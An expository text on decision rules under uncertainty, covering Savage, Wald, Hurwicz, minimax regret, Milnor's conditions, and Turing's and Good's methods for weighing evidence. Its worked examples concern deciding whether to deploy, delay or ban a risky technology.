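Under a literal reading of Savage's theory, a person would make one decision in a lifetime. They would list every possible policy for the rest of their life and every possible state of the universe, then choose the best policy. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", and pointed out that people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He meant the theory for what he called small worlds, simplified problems that leave out most distinctions between states. He could give no general rule for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might always be a matter of judgement and experience.

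The outcomes in a small world are themselves uncertain prospects. In one of Savage's examples, Jones is choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. A simple table treats each outcome as a definite good, but the value of the convertible depends on whether Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he would want the thousand dollars if someone in his family fell ill.

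This simplification can distort the probabilities as well as the utilities. Suppose an official's probability of harm is 0.05, and prize money would be worth only half as much to them if the technology turned out to be harmful. The values of a bet on harm and a bet on safety are then proportional to 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025 and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Anyone who assumed the prize was equally valuable in both states would infer from these bets that the official's probability of harm was 0.025/(0.025 + 0.95), or about 0.026. The government should delay at a probability of 0.05, but it would deploy if it relied on the inferred 0.026.

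Savage derived the general formula behind this calculation. He showed that a small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still give different probabilities from the full problem. He thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but he could not find a workable test for such cases and called that a "ground for caution". He gave a lottery as an example of a safe case, because the winning number does not normally affect how much a car is worth. A large catastrophe, by contrast, can change the value of almost any prize.

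### The worst-case rule

Some members of the Cowles Commission extended expected utility while others worked on choice without probabilities. The table applies four rules to the choice between deploying, delaying and banning the technology. The figures are utilities except in the last row, where a smaller number is better.

| Rule | Figure compared | Deploy now | Delay and test | Ban | Choice |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
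| Worst-case | Worst outcome | −1000 | −90 | 0 | Ban |
| Equal chances | Average outcome | −450 | −10 | 0 | Ban |
| Hurwicz | 0.75 × best + 0.25 × worst | −175 | 30 | 0 | Delay |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret | 1000 | 90 | 100 | Delay |

The worst-case rule is to choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad. According to Hansson, the mathematician John von Neumann first proposed it for games against an intelligent opponent, and the statistician Abraham Wald extended it in 1950 to choices where the other "player" is nature. Nature, unlike an opponent in a game, has no reason to pick whatever hurts the chooser most. Savage reports that Wald never argued for the rule and said only that it might appeal to some people.

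The rule depends only on the worst outcome. The government would still ban the technology if delay could lose only 1 unit instead of 90, or if the benefit of a safe technology were a million times greater.

The worst-case rule can also make evidence useless. In an example from Savage, someone suspects that a ladder is defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 unit. Using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and leads to an injury worth −10 if it is not. Suppose a free test of the ladder gives the wrong answer one time in twenty. If the ladder is defective, a person who uses it only when it passes the test has an expected payoff of −1 × 0.95 − 10 × 0.05 = −1.45. This is worse than the −1 from throwing it away, so the worst-case rule requires throwing the ladder away whatever the test shows. A more accurate test would not help unless it never passed a defective ladder.

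### Equal chances

The equal-chances rule gives every state the same probability and then maximises expected utility. It is usually named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, although Hansson traces its principle to Jacob Bernoulli. With two states, the probability of harm is one-half, so a ban beats delay by only 10 units and deployment is far behind.

The result depends on how someone divides the states. Suppose an engineer points out two ways the technology could be safe, with the same payoffs. There are now three states, so the probability of harm falls to one-third and the expected utility of delay rises from −10 to about 17. The rule now recommends delay, although nobody has learned anything about the danger. If the engineer listed 31 ways of being safe and one of being harmful, the rule would recommend immediate deployment. Keynes had found the same fault in the principle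 of indifference. Using the rule requires a reason to treat the listed states as equally probable, such as the equal pockets of a wheel, and a list of ways a technology might be safe doesn't provide one.

### Hurwicz's weight on the best outcome

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between looking only at the worst outcome and looking only at the best. The chooser picks a weight, α, between 0 and 1, and gives each act the score

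α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome

A cautious person uses a small α and an optimist uses a large one. At α = 0, this is the worst-case rule. Some writers, including Hansson, use α as the weight on the worst outcome instead.

Deployment scores 100α − 1000(1 − α), or 1100α − 1000. Delay scores 70α − 90(1 − α), or 160α − 90, and a ban scores 0. Under the rule, the best choice is a ban when α is below 90/160 = 0.5625, delay when α is between that value and 910/940 (about 0.968), and deployment when α is higher.

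These thresholds are equivalent to the ones for expected utility. Delay was best there when the probability of harm was between about 0.032 and 0.4375, so the probability of safety was between 0.5625 and about 0.968. The scores match because deployment and delay both have their best outcome when the technology is safe, so α weights their outcomes just as a probability of safety would. An official who says they cannot estimate that probability, but that a weight of 0.75 feels suitably cautious, has in effect estimated the probability of safety at 0.75.

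α does not work well as a probability. It describes the chooser's temperament, so evidence about the technology gives no reason to change it. The state it applies to can also change with the option being scored. Suppose the government could buy an antidote that is worth 40 if the technology is harmful and −10 if it is safe. With α at 0.75, the rule scores delay as if safety had a probability of 0.75, and the antidote as if harm had that probability.

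Hurwicz's rule also ignores everything between the best and worst outcomes, and this is hard to avoid. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of a theorem that Hurwicz proved in 1951 and later refined with the economist Kenneth Arrow. Only the best and worst outcomes can matter if four conditions hold: preferences are transitive, the names of the states do not matter, an act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall, and merging two states makes no difference when each act being compared has the same outcome in both.

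The proof is short for three states. Suppose one act yields (0, 0, 100) and another yields (100, 100, 0). Each act has the same payoff in the first two states, so those states can be merged. The acts then yield (0, 100) and (100, 0), which are equally good if the names of the states don't matter. The original acts must therefore be equally good too. Since the order of the states is also irrelevant, (100, 100, 0) is as good as (0, 100, 100), and so (0, 0, 100) is as good as (0, 100, 100). An act that yields (0, 60, 100) is at least as good as (0, 0, 100) and no better than (0, 100, 100), so all three are equally good.

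Most people would say that 0, 100, 100 is better than 0, 0, 100, since it pays more in one state and never pays less. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* points out that requiring this ranking as well makes the conditions contradict one another.

### Minimax regret

Savage also developed a rule based on regret, the difference between an act's payoff in a given state and the best payoff available in that state. He called this difference "loss" because he thought "regret" too emotional a word. The rule selects the act whose largest regret is smallest.

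If the technology is safe, the best act is deployment, so delay has a regret of 30 and a ban a regret of 100. If it is harmful, the best act is a ban, so delay has a regret of 90 and deployment a regret of 1,000. The largest regret is 1,000 for deployment, 100 for a ban and 90 for delay, so delay is the choice under the rule.

Savage also allowed the chooser to pick an act at random. The government could lower its largest expected regret to 56.25 by drawing lots, with a 62.5 per cent chance of delay and a 37.5 per cent chance of a ban, but it would have trouble defending that procedure to the public.

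Minimax regret is cautious in a different way from the worst-case rule. Hansson compares three methods of storing nuclear waste when the rock may stay stable, a geological catastrophe may occur, or people may break into the store. The first method has utilities of −1, −100 and −100 in these states, and the second has −20, −50 and −110. The third is much worse in both disasters. Under the worst-case rule, the first method is best because its lowest utility is −100, compared with −110 for the second. Under minimax regret, the second is best because it is 50 units better than the first in a geological catastrophe and only 19 units worse if the rock stays stable and 10 units worse if people break in.

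The regret rule also uses evidence. For the ladder, relying on the test has a largest expected regret of 0.45, compared with 2 for throwing the ladder away. Savage thought the rule was most useful when a cheap test could make the largest regret small, since a person could then follow the rule without much fear of a serious mistake.

The rule's main defect is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose an adviser suggests banning the technology and also building defences against its use elsewhere. This would be worth −20 if the technology is safe and 50 if it is harmful.

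| Act | Safe | Harmful | Largest regret among three acts | Largest regret among four acts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deploy now | 100 | −1000 | 1000 | 1050 |
| Delay and test | 70 | −90 | 90 | 140 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ban and build defences | −20 | 50 | – | 120 |

The new act raises the best payoff in the harmful state from 0 to 50, which adds 50 to the regret of every other act in that state. The government now prefers a simple ban over delay, although it does not want the defences and has learned nothing about the technology. Anyone who could add an option to the list could influence the decision.

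The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection, and Savage compared the behaviour to a shopper switching from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has goose. Savage replied that nobody claimed the rule picks the best act, and that it was only a rule of thumb.

The regret rule is a poor rule of thumb when people know something about the probabilities. Savage imagined an even bet of five dollars that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Someone following the rule would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, but any of Savage's readers would gladly have bet against obsolescence. In the preface to the second edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

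Savage had also proposed a version for groups whose members agree about utilities but not about probabilities, such as a jury. For each act, each member calculates how much expected utility the group would lose by choosing it instead of the act that member thinks best. The group then chooses the act whose largest loss is smallest. Suppose one adviser gives harm a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.30. The largest loss is 252 units for deployment, 89 for a ban and about 21 for delay, so the group should delay. This version uses what the advisers know, but the choice still depends on which acts are on the list.

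### Why no rule meets every condition

In *Games Against Nature*, the American mathematician John Milnor (1951) listed conditions that a good rule might be expected to meet and found that each of the four rules breaks at least one. All four put the acts in a definite order, ignore the names of the states, and rank one act above another if it is better in every state. They differ on the conditions below.

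| Condition | Worst-case | Equal chances | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new act does not change the order of the old ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding the same amount to every act in one state changes nothing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Listing a state twice changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A coin toss between two equally good acts is no worse than either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

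An example shows why someone would want the second condition. Suppose the country would receive aid worth 1,000 units if the technology turned out to be harmful, whatever the government had done. The aid gives no reason to choose one act over another. Yet the worst outcomes become 0 for deployment, 70 for delay and 0 for a ban, so the choice under the worst-case rule changes from a ban to delay. Under Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 0.75, the choice changes from delay to a ban.

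Hurwicz's rule violates the fourth condition because mixing two acts can remove their best outcomes. Suppose the rule puts a weight of 0.75 on the best outcome. An act that pays 100 in one state and 0 in the other scores 75, and so does an act with the two payoffs swapped. A coin toss between them has an expected payoff of 50 in each state, so it scores 50.

No rule can meet all the conditions, because they contradict one another. Suppose one act pays 0, 30 and 60 in three states and another pays 30, 60 and 0. They are equally good, since only the order of the payoffs differs. Subtracting 30 from both acts in the second state and adding 30 to both in the third changes the payoffs to 0, 0, 90 and 30, 30, 30, and the acts must still be equally good. Each act now pays the same in the first two states, so those count as one state listed twice. An act that pays 0 and 90 is therefore as good as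 one that pays 30 and 30.

If we now start with two states, an act that pays 0 in the first and 45 in the second is as good as one that pays 45 in the first and 0 in the second. Adding 45 to each act's payoff in the second state makes 0 and 90 as good as 45 and 45. A certain 30 would therefore be as good as a certain 45, which is absurd.

The equal-chances rule avoids the contradiction because it counts a state twice if someone lists it twice. The worst-case rule and Hurwicz's rule avoid it because payments that are the same for every act can change their rankings. Minimax regret lets the comparison between two acts depend on what else is available, so the steps of the argument cannot be combined. Expected utility with personal probabilities avoids the contradiction by letting the names of the states matter, because harm may be less probable than safety, and by giving a merged state the combined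 probability of its parts. It can then meet all the other conditions, but only if the government is willing to choose a value of p.

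## Turing's methods for weighing evidence, 1940 to 1953

A government can know that it needs a value of p without knowing how to find one. The British mathematician Alan Turing faced a practical version of this problem during the Second World War, when he worked on German ciphers at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. He often began with little more than a guess about how a cipher worked, and had to combine it with many clues that were almost worthless by themselves.

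Turing explained his methods in two papers that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, kept classified until 2012, according to *The statistician Alan Turing* (Albers, 2017). I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, had already published and extended many of the ideas by then.

### Statistics and judgement

In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, Turing (2015) defined the probability of an event as the proportion of cases in which we can expect it to happen, given certain evidence. If 20 per cent of men live to 70, and all we know about Hitler is that he is a man, the probability that he will live to 70 is 0.2. If we also know that he is 52, we should use the proportion of 52-year-old men who reach 70, which Turing put at one-half. The probability depends on the evidence, as in Keynes's theory, but Turing also tied it to counting cases, as Knight had.

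Turing observed that the evidence usually has one part that allows statistics or calculation and "a less definite part" that people can only judge. Suppose a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, and P appears five times in a message of fifty letters. An analyst can use statistics to estimate how often E, the most common letter in English, should appear in a message of that length. Before anyone counts the letters, the chance that P stands for E is 1/26, which requires only the judgement that the sender chose the key at random. For other questions, Turing had to guess the starting probability.

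### From initial odds to final odds

Turing combined the two parts with what he called the factor principle, which is a form of Bayes' theorem. His example was a man who died in bed. Suppose that one man in five dies of heart failure, that two-thirds of those men die in their beds, and that only a quarter of other men do. (Turing admitted that his facts were "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate".)

Out of 60 men, 12 die of heart failure, 8 of them in bed. The other 48 die of something else, 12 of them in bed. If we know that a man died in bed, he is one of these 20, and the odds that he died of heart failure are 8 to 12, or 2 to 3. The odds were 1 to 4 before, so the evidence has multiplied them by 8/3. This factor is the fraction of heart failure deaths that happen in bed, two-thirds, divided by the fraction of other deaths that do, one-quarter.

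The same reasoning works for any theory. Let p be the initial probability of the theory, a the probability of the evidence if the theory is true, and b the probability of the evidence if it is false. Out of N cases, the theory is true and the evidence appears in Npa, while the theory is false and the evidence appears in N(1 − p)b. Dividing the first number by the second gives

final odds = initial odds × a/b

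Turing called a/b the factor in favour of the theory. Only this ratio matters, so evidence can be strong even if it is improbable under both theories. Good recalled in *Weight of Evidence* that when he told Turing the principle was essentially an application of Bayes's theorem, Turing replied, "I suppose so."

### Decibans

Each new piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds again. Codebreakers sometimes had thousands of factors to multiply by hand, so Turing took logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the factor is the weight of evidence, and he measured it in decibans:

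weight of evidence in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(a/b)

Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and minus ten decibans divide them by ten. One deciban multiplies them by about 1.26, which Good thought was roughly the smallest change in evidence that a person can notice. The unit's name is a joke about Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' score sheets were printed, and the technique that used the sheets was called Banburismus. According to Good, the early entries had a decimal point, as in 3.6. He suggested using whole numbers of half-decibans instead, which reduced writing and eyestrain.

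Turing added two more facts about the man who died in bed.

| Evidence | Share if heart failure | Share if another cause | Factor | Decibans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 8/3 | 4.3 |
| Father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 12/5 | 3.8 |
| Bedroom on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Total | | | 64 | 18.1 |

The initial odds of 1 to 4 are worth about −6 decibans. Adding 18.1 gives 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. The probability that the man died of heart failure has risen from 0.2 to about 0.94.

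The addition is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent both among men who die of heart failure and among men who die of other causes. If a neighbour reports that the man never climbed stairs to go to bed, adding another ten decibans would count the evidence about his bedroom twice and raise the odds from 16:1 to 160:1.

Turing used the same arithmetic to break a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, using a sequence of shifts that repeats every ten letters. The first, eleventh and twenty-first letters, and so on, therefore have the same shift. He decoded these letters with each of the 26 possible shifts and added up the scores of the resulting letters. An E scored 5 decibans because it is common in English, and a Q scored −13 because it is rare. The best shift scored 21.5 decibans in total. Adding this to its initial odds of 1 to 25, or −14 decibans, gave odds of about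 5 to 1 in its favour.

The second paper, *Paper on Statistics of Repetitions* (Turing, 2015), applied the method to pairs of messages. If two messages use the same machine settings, their letters coincide more often than the 1 time in 26 expected by chance. Each run of matching letters adds to the score, longer runs add more, and every letter of overlap subtracts a little. Turing then added the logarithm of the initial odds, so this method also needed a starting probability.

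### Three messages with the same two letters

The most doubtful starting probability in the papers comes from an example about a new kind of cipher traffic. Only three messages are available, and all of them have V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th. The problem is to judge whether this is a rule of the cipher or a coincidence.

Turing guessed that the initial chance of such a rule was about 1 in 5,000,000, by multiplying three numbers. He put the chance that a cipher fixes two consecutive letters somewhere after the tenth at about 1/500, which he called a complete guess. The chance that they would be the 17th and 18th was about 1/15, also a guess but a slightly better one. The chance that they would be V and G was 1/676, since there are 26 × 26 possible pairs.

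If the rule holds, all three messages are certain to have VG in those places. If the letters are random, the chance is 1/676 for each message, so the three messages multiply the odds by 676³, or about 309 million. Dividing by 5 million gives odds of about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. After two messages, the odds would still have been about 11 to 1 against it.

The result depends on the initial guess, but less so as evidence accumulates. If the chance of the rule had really been 1 in 50 million, the odds after three messages would be only 6 to 1 in its favor. A fourth message with the same pair would raise them to about 4,000 to 1. Someone with a poor initial guess can therefore reach a good conclusion if the evidence is strong enough and they can work out how probable it is under each theory. A government worried about an unprecedented disaster may lack both strong evidence and a way to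 work out those probabilities.

### Theories that nobody has suggested

After this calculation, Turing warned that the argument was "to some extent fallacious". He had assumed that either VG always appears in those places or the letters there are random. But the pair might be fixed only for that day, with a different pair on other days. The cipher might use one of four pairs, and VG might have come up three times by chance. Or VG might stand for a common pair of letters such as TH. Turing called the possibilities endless and advised always remembering "the possibility of there being other theories not yet suggested".

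Suppose someone suggests that the pair changes daily, and that this was initially three times as probable as a permanent rule. Both theories predict the three messages with certainty. The relative probabilities of a permanent rule, a daily rule and coincidence are now about 62 to 185 to 1. The probability of a permanent rule falls from about 98 per cent to 25 per cent, although the messages have not changed.

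A permanent rule is also still about 60 times as probable as coincidence, the other original theory. D'Agostini makes the general point in *A defense of Columbo* (2010) that adding a hypothesis changes the absolute probabilities of the others but not their relative probabilities. Anyone who turns relative odds into a probability assumes that the list of theories is complete.

Turing mentioned one way to detect an incomplete list. When he compared all 26 shifts of a cipher, he added up how well each accounted for the letters. He observed that this total is also evidence about the assumptions behind the comparison, such as the type of cipher. If every shift accounts for the letters badly, the message probably uses some other cipher. He promised to return to the subject but did not do so in the surviving paper. The check would not have helped with VG, because the permanent rule fitted the messages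 perfectly.

### When to stop collecting evidence

Someone who keeps a running total of decibans can choose in advance when to stop collecting evidence. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good credits Turing with the idea of accepting a theory when the total reaches an upper threshold, rejecting it when the total falls below a lower one, and collecting more evidence in between. Statisticians call this sequential analysis. Abraham Wald developed it independently some years later and took the mathematics much further.

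In one of Good's examples, a die is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six one-third of the time. Each six gives a factor of (1/3)/(1/6) = 2 in favour of loading, or about 3 decibans. Any other number gives a factor of (2/3)/(5/6) = 4/5, or about −1 deciban. On average, the total rises by about 0.36 decibans per throw if the die is loaded and falls by about 0.31 if it is fair. With thresholds at 20 and −20 decibans, the test should therefore take about 56 throws on average if the die is loaded and 65 if it is fair. Turing made estimates of this kind to judge whether Banburismus would be worth the effort.

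He also noticed that the factor in favour of a false theory is 1 on average. For a fair die, the average factor in favour of loading is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. Since a factor cannot be negative, it can be 100 or more in at most one case in a hundred. A fair die therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching the 20-deciban threshold for loading, however long someone keeps throwing it.

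Turing also found that the average weight of evidence for a true theory is never negative. Good concluded that looking at new evidence can never be wrong on average if the evidence is free. Under the worst-case rule, by contrast, Savage's ladder owner had to ignore a free test.

The thresholds for choosing between deploying, delaying and banning a technology come from the payoffs. The government should deploy if the odds of harm are below about 1 to 30 (−15 decibans), and ban if they are above 7 to 9 (−1 deciban). Suppose its advisers put the probability of harm anywhere from 0.01 to 0.30, or odds from 1 to 99 to 3 to 7. A test result that is twenty times as probable if the technology is safe as if it is harmful would lower the highest odds to 3 to 140, so every adviser should favour deployment. A result a hundred times as probable if the technology is harmful would raise the lowest odds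 to 100 to 99, so they should all favour a ban.

Strong evidence can thus settle the choice even if the advisers never agree on a value of p. But they have to agree on how probable the test result would be if the technology were safe, and how probable it would be if the technology were harmful. The codebreakers could estimate such probabilities by counting letters, but for a new technology the advisers may have to guess them too.

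### How much the weight of evidence varies

The same experiment can produce stronger evidence on one run than on another. While assessing Banburismus, Turing calculated the size of this variation when the weight of evidence in favour of a true theory follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The calculation is simplest in natural logarithms, with μ as the mean weight and σ² as the variance, which measures the spread.

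By definition, a weight of x means that the evidence is eˣ times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false. So the distribution of weights for a false theory is the distribution for a true theory multiplied by e⁻ˣ. Multiplying a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² by e⁻ˣ produces another bell curve with the same variance, a mean of μ − σ², and an area of e^(σ²/2 − μ). This area is the total probability, so it must be 1. That makes σ² = 2μ, and the mean for a false theory is therefore −μ.

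When the weight of evidence is measured in decibans, its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about three times the square root of its mean. Good applied this to an experiment expected to yield 16 decibans, a factor of 40. The standard deviation is then 12 decibans, so there is a one in six chance of getting more than 28 decibans (a factor of over 600) and the same chance of getting less than 4 (a factor of only 2.5). There is also a 1 in 740 chance that the evidence will favour the false theory by a factor of more than 100.

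Jenkins (2020), in *Using evidence to make decisions*, found a similar spread in a simulation. He generated noisy measurements of a line in a spectrum and compared two theories about its shape. The first set of data favoured the correct shape by 335 to 1. When he repeated the simulation 1,000 times, the results ranged from evidence hardly worth mentioning to evidence that a standard scale calls "decisive", meaning more than 100 to 1. Someone who required decisive evidence would have recognised the correct shape less than 40 per cent of the time.

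This variation matters to someone planning an experiment, who needs to know how often the result will be too weak to use. It does not make the odds wrong for someone who has already seen the data, as long as the factors are correct. Jenkins concludes that the right threshold depends on the gains and losses. In his military example, a false alarm could mean shooting down one's own pilot.

### Estimating the chance of something new

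Turing also found a way to estimate the chance of seeing something not yet observed. Sampson's *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation* describes an observer who logs the first thousand birds seen in a garden. The log contains 212 sparrows, 109 robins, 58 blackbirds and smaller numbers of other species, including several seen only once. A nightingale sometimes visits but is not among the thousand. If the observer estimates each species' probability by its share of the sample, the nightingale gets a probability of zero.

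Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published Turing's solution and gave him much of the credit. Let N be the number of observations and n₁ the number of species seen exactly once. Then

chance that the next observation is a new species ≈ n₁/N

The reason is that, if the order of the birds makes no difference, each of the thousand is equally likely to have arrived last. The last bird was new to the list only if its species appears once in the log. If six species appear once, six of the thousand birds meet this condition, so the chance that the last bird was new is about 0.6 per cent. The chance for the next bird is almost the same.

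The algebra gives the same result. A species that makes up a share q of the population is missed N times and then seen on the next observation with probability q(1 − q)ᴺ. It appears exactly once in N observations with probability Nq(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹. When q is small, dividing the second probability by N gives approximately the first, and summing over all species gives the formula.

The observer must then lower the probabilities of the species already on the list to make room for new ones. A species seen r times counts as if the observer had seen it

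r* = (r + 1)nᵣ₊₁/nᵣ

times, where nᵣ is the number of species seen exactly r times. If six species appeared once and two appeared twice, each species seen once counts as 2 × 2/6, or about 0.67 sightings. Good recommended smoothing the numbers nᵣ before using the formula, because small counts are erratic. The estimate of new species is also more reliable when n₁ is large.

This gives a probability for the column headed "something else" in a decision table, but only if the observations are a random sample from one population and the next observation comes from that same population. A log of birds seen in winter cannot be used to estimate the chance of seeing a new species in spring, when migrating birds arrive. If an agency has records of 200 accidents with a technology, including ten kinds that happened only once, the chance that the next accident will be of a new kind is about 5 per cent,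 unless the technology or its use has changed. The estimate does not show how bad the new accident would be, so the agency still cannot assign a utility to the "something else" column.

The method does not apply to Turing's worry about theories not yet suggested. Codebreakers do not draw theories at random from a fixed population, so the number of theories they have thought of only once cannot be used to estimate how many they have missed. The method also does not help with a catastrophe that would happen only once, because there is no sample to count.

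### Two meanings of "weight"

Weight of evidence differs from Keynes's weight of argument. Opposing pieces of evidence offset each other when measured in decibans, but every relevant piece adds to Keynes's weight. Suppose someone throws the suspect die four times and gets one six. The six adds 3.0 decibans in favour of loading, and the other three throws together subtract 2.9. The net weight of evidence is 0.1 deciban, so the odds have hardly changed, but each of the four throws has added to the weight of argument.

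In the discussion of Good's paper, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld suggested that Keynes had been looking for a way to tell when there was enough evidence to act. Good replied that Keynes's concept was "crummy", and compared it to weighing the documents on which the evidence is printed. For anyone who insisted on a number for it, he suggested adding up the decibans without their minus signs. That gives 5.9 for the four throws. Treating the four throws as a single piece of evidence gives 0.1 instead, so the suggestion works only if there is a natural way to divide the evidence.

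Good was right that his definition is closer to what people mean when they say the weight of evidence favours one side. But it does not replace Keynes's idea, because decibans do not show that a person knows more about one of Keynes's two urns than about the other.

### What Turing did not provide

Neither of Turing's papers gives a general rule for choosing an act when the probabilities are unknown. When he lacked a probability, he guessed one and continued the calculation. He came closest to giving advice on action in a remark about cribs, which are guesses at part of a message's original text. Testing a crib fully meant working through 91 hypotheses, while scoring it first took only a minute, so Turing called this "certainly worth doing".

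In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, Good (1979) credits Turing with the deciban, sequential analysis, the result on variation and the estimate for new species, but not with a decision rule. He recalled that Turing used search trees, which lay out possible steps and their results as branches, but without "the full explicit apparatus of expected utilities". Later attempts to build a method for making decisions without known probabilities start from other work. For example, Marsay (2016) starts from Keynes's *Treatise* in *Decision-making under radical uncertainty*.

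Turing used expected weight of evidence to judge Banburismus, and Good said this treated weight of evidence as a substitute for utility. The substitute was reasonable when the aim was simply to find the right key, but Good did not think it could fully replace expected utility in deciding when to stop gathering evidence. A judge who is a million to one sure of the verdict ends the trial because more evidence is not worth the time, and that depends on how much harm delay or a wrong verdict would do.

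After the war, Turing was more interested in building computers, and Good developed the statistics. Shiu (2024), in *The Legacy of Bletchley Park on UK Mathematics*, records that Turing read and commented on the 1946 draft of Good's first book, *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. Cambridge University Press rejected the book, and it came out with another publisher in 1950. Good later allowed a range of values, where Turing had used a single number even for his wildest guesses.

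## I. J. Good's rules for imprecise probabilities, 1950 to 1983

Even a large error in Turing's guess of 1 in 5,000,000 would have mattered little, because the three messages were strong enough evidence to outweigh it. Good wanted a theory that would also work when the evidence is weaker and nobody knows enough to justify a single number. In *Good Thinking* (1983), a collection of his papers, he called his view "a compromise between the views of Keynes and Ramsey".

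Good treated probabilities as personal degrees of belief, as Ramsey did, but he agreed with Keynes that people can't always judge which of two probabilities is greater. A person's judgements may therefore fit a range of values, whose ends are the lower and upper probabilities. Good often replaced the range with a single number for convenience. When he did this in his work on weight of evidence, he added that he had said in about fifty publications that partially ordered probabilities were more fundamental.

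Good also used Keynes's idea that evidence justifies a definite degree of belief. He called this degree of belief a "credibility", and thought it healthy for people to treat their own probabilities as estimates of credibilities, although nobody can reach that ideal.

### The black box

Good compared the theory of probability to a black box. A person puts in judgements, and the box applies the axioms of probability to produce conclusions the person may not have noticed. The judgements are usually inequalities, such as "this event is more probable than that one". People find these easier to make than exact estimates.

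Suppose a new technology could cause harm through either an accident or misuse, but not both. An official makes four judgements about a, the probability of an accident, and m, the probability of misuse.

| Judgement | Inequality |
|---|---|
| An accident is at least as probable as drawing a named ticket from 200 | a ≥ 0.005 |
| An accident is no more probable than drawing a named ticket from 10 | a ≤ 0.1 |
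| Misuse is at least as probable as an accident | m ≥ a |
| Misuse is at most twice as probable as an accident | m ≤ 2a |

The probability of harm, p, is a + m, so it lies between 2a and 3a. Since a is between 0.005 and 0.1, harm has a lower probability of 0.01 and an upper probability of 0.30. The official never estimated p directly, but these bounds follow from the four judgements and the axioms. The probability that the technology is safe is then between 0.70 and 0.99.

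The box can preserve a ranking even when two ranges overlap. Here a is between 0.005 and 0.1 and m is between 0.005 and 0.2, so the ranges alone do not show which is greater. But the official's judgement that misuse is at least as probable as an accident still holds.

A preference between acts can also go into the box. With the payoffs used earlier for deploying, delaying and banning the technology, deployment is better than a ban only if p is below one in eleven, or about 0.09. An official who is sure that deployment is better has therefore judged that p is below this value, and the upper probability falls from 0.30 to about 0.09.

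If the official also thinks that safety is less than twice as probable as harm, then p must be greater than one-third, which contradicts the upper probability of 0.30. At least one judgement must be wrong, but the axioms do not show which one, so the official has to reconsider them. According to *Good Thinking*, this is the main purpose of the theory. Good found it paradoxical that statisticians who refused to check their judgements in this way called themselves objective.

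Like Ramsey's betting argument, the box tests only consistency. If the official has badly underestimated the danger of misuse, the range will be too low even though it is consistent.

### Expected utility and the cost of thinking

Good presented "Rational Decisions" at a Royal Statistical Society conference in Cambridge in 1951 and published it the next year. Its central principle is to maximise expected utility per unit of time, summed over the future, with later years counting for less because the person may not live to see them. Good called this "the only fundamental principle of rational behavior". He concluded from it that as people get older, it becomes more important to use what they already know instead of learning more.

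He then listed complications. Calculation takes time, and in an emergency a quick random choice can be better than no choice. People also need to convince others, which is why Newton recast arguments from calculus as geometry. Insurance can be worth buying for peace of mind even if the worry is irrational.

An adviser's interests may also differ from the firm's. If he recommends an invention and it fails, he may take the blame, so he may recommend against inventions that are worth the risk. Good suggested that the adviser estimate the probabilities and that the firm make the decision and take responsibility for it.

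The firm then needs a way to reward honest estimates, and Good proposed a logarithmic fee. Suppose an adviser states a probability of harm q. The firm pays £1,000 × ln(2q) if the technology turns out harmful and £1,000 × ln(2(1 − q)) if it turns out safe. (A negative fee means the adviser pays the firm.) An adviser who believes the probability is 0.05 can expect £495 for saying so, £453 for saying 0.01 and £294 for saying 0.30. The honest answer always has the highest expected fee. An adviser who said harm was impossible would face an unlimited penalty if it happened.

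The fee works only if someone can eventually observe the result and the payment can be made, so it would not encourage honesty about a catastrophe that left nobody to pay or collect. It also requires a single probability, so an adviser whose judgements allow anything from 0.01 to 0.30 would have to choose one value in that range.

### The lowest-expectation rule

When p has a range, expected utility usually has one too.

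| Act | Expected utility at p = 0.01 | Expected utility at p = 0.30 | Lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deploy now | 89 | −230 | −230 |
| Delay and test | 68.4 | 22 | 22 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The government can reject a ban without any new rule, because delay is better than a ban at every value of p in the range. But the choice between deployment and delay depends on which value it uses. Good observed that in ordinary life people in this position make up their minds, look for more evidence, or deliberately toss a coin.

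Wald's worst-case (minimax) rule would recommend a ban, but in *Good Thinking* Good describes minimax solutions as prudent rather than rational. He thought they were useful against a strong opponent, when there was no time to find anything better, or when a player wanted to avoid too large a probability of a large loss, as in poker. The last reason depends on a probability, which the worst-case rule does not use.

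Good's alternative uses whatever the person does know about the probabilities. He stated it as a generalisation of Wald's theory, in terms of losses: consider every initial probability that fits the person's judgements, find the largest expected loss for each act, and choose the act for which that figure is smallest. If a loss is simply a negative utility, this means choosing the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. The lowest figures here are −230, 22 and 0, so the government should delay. (If losses are regrets, it becomes Savage's rule for groups that disagree about probabilities, which also favours delay in this case.)

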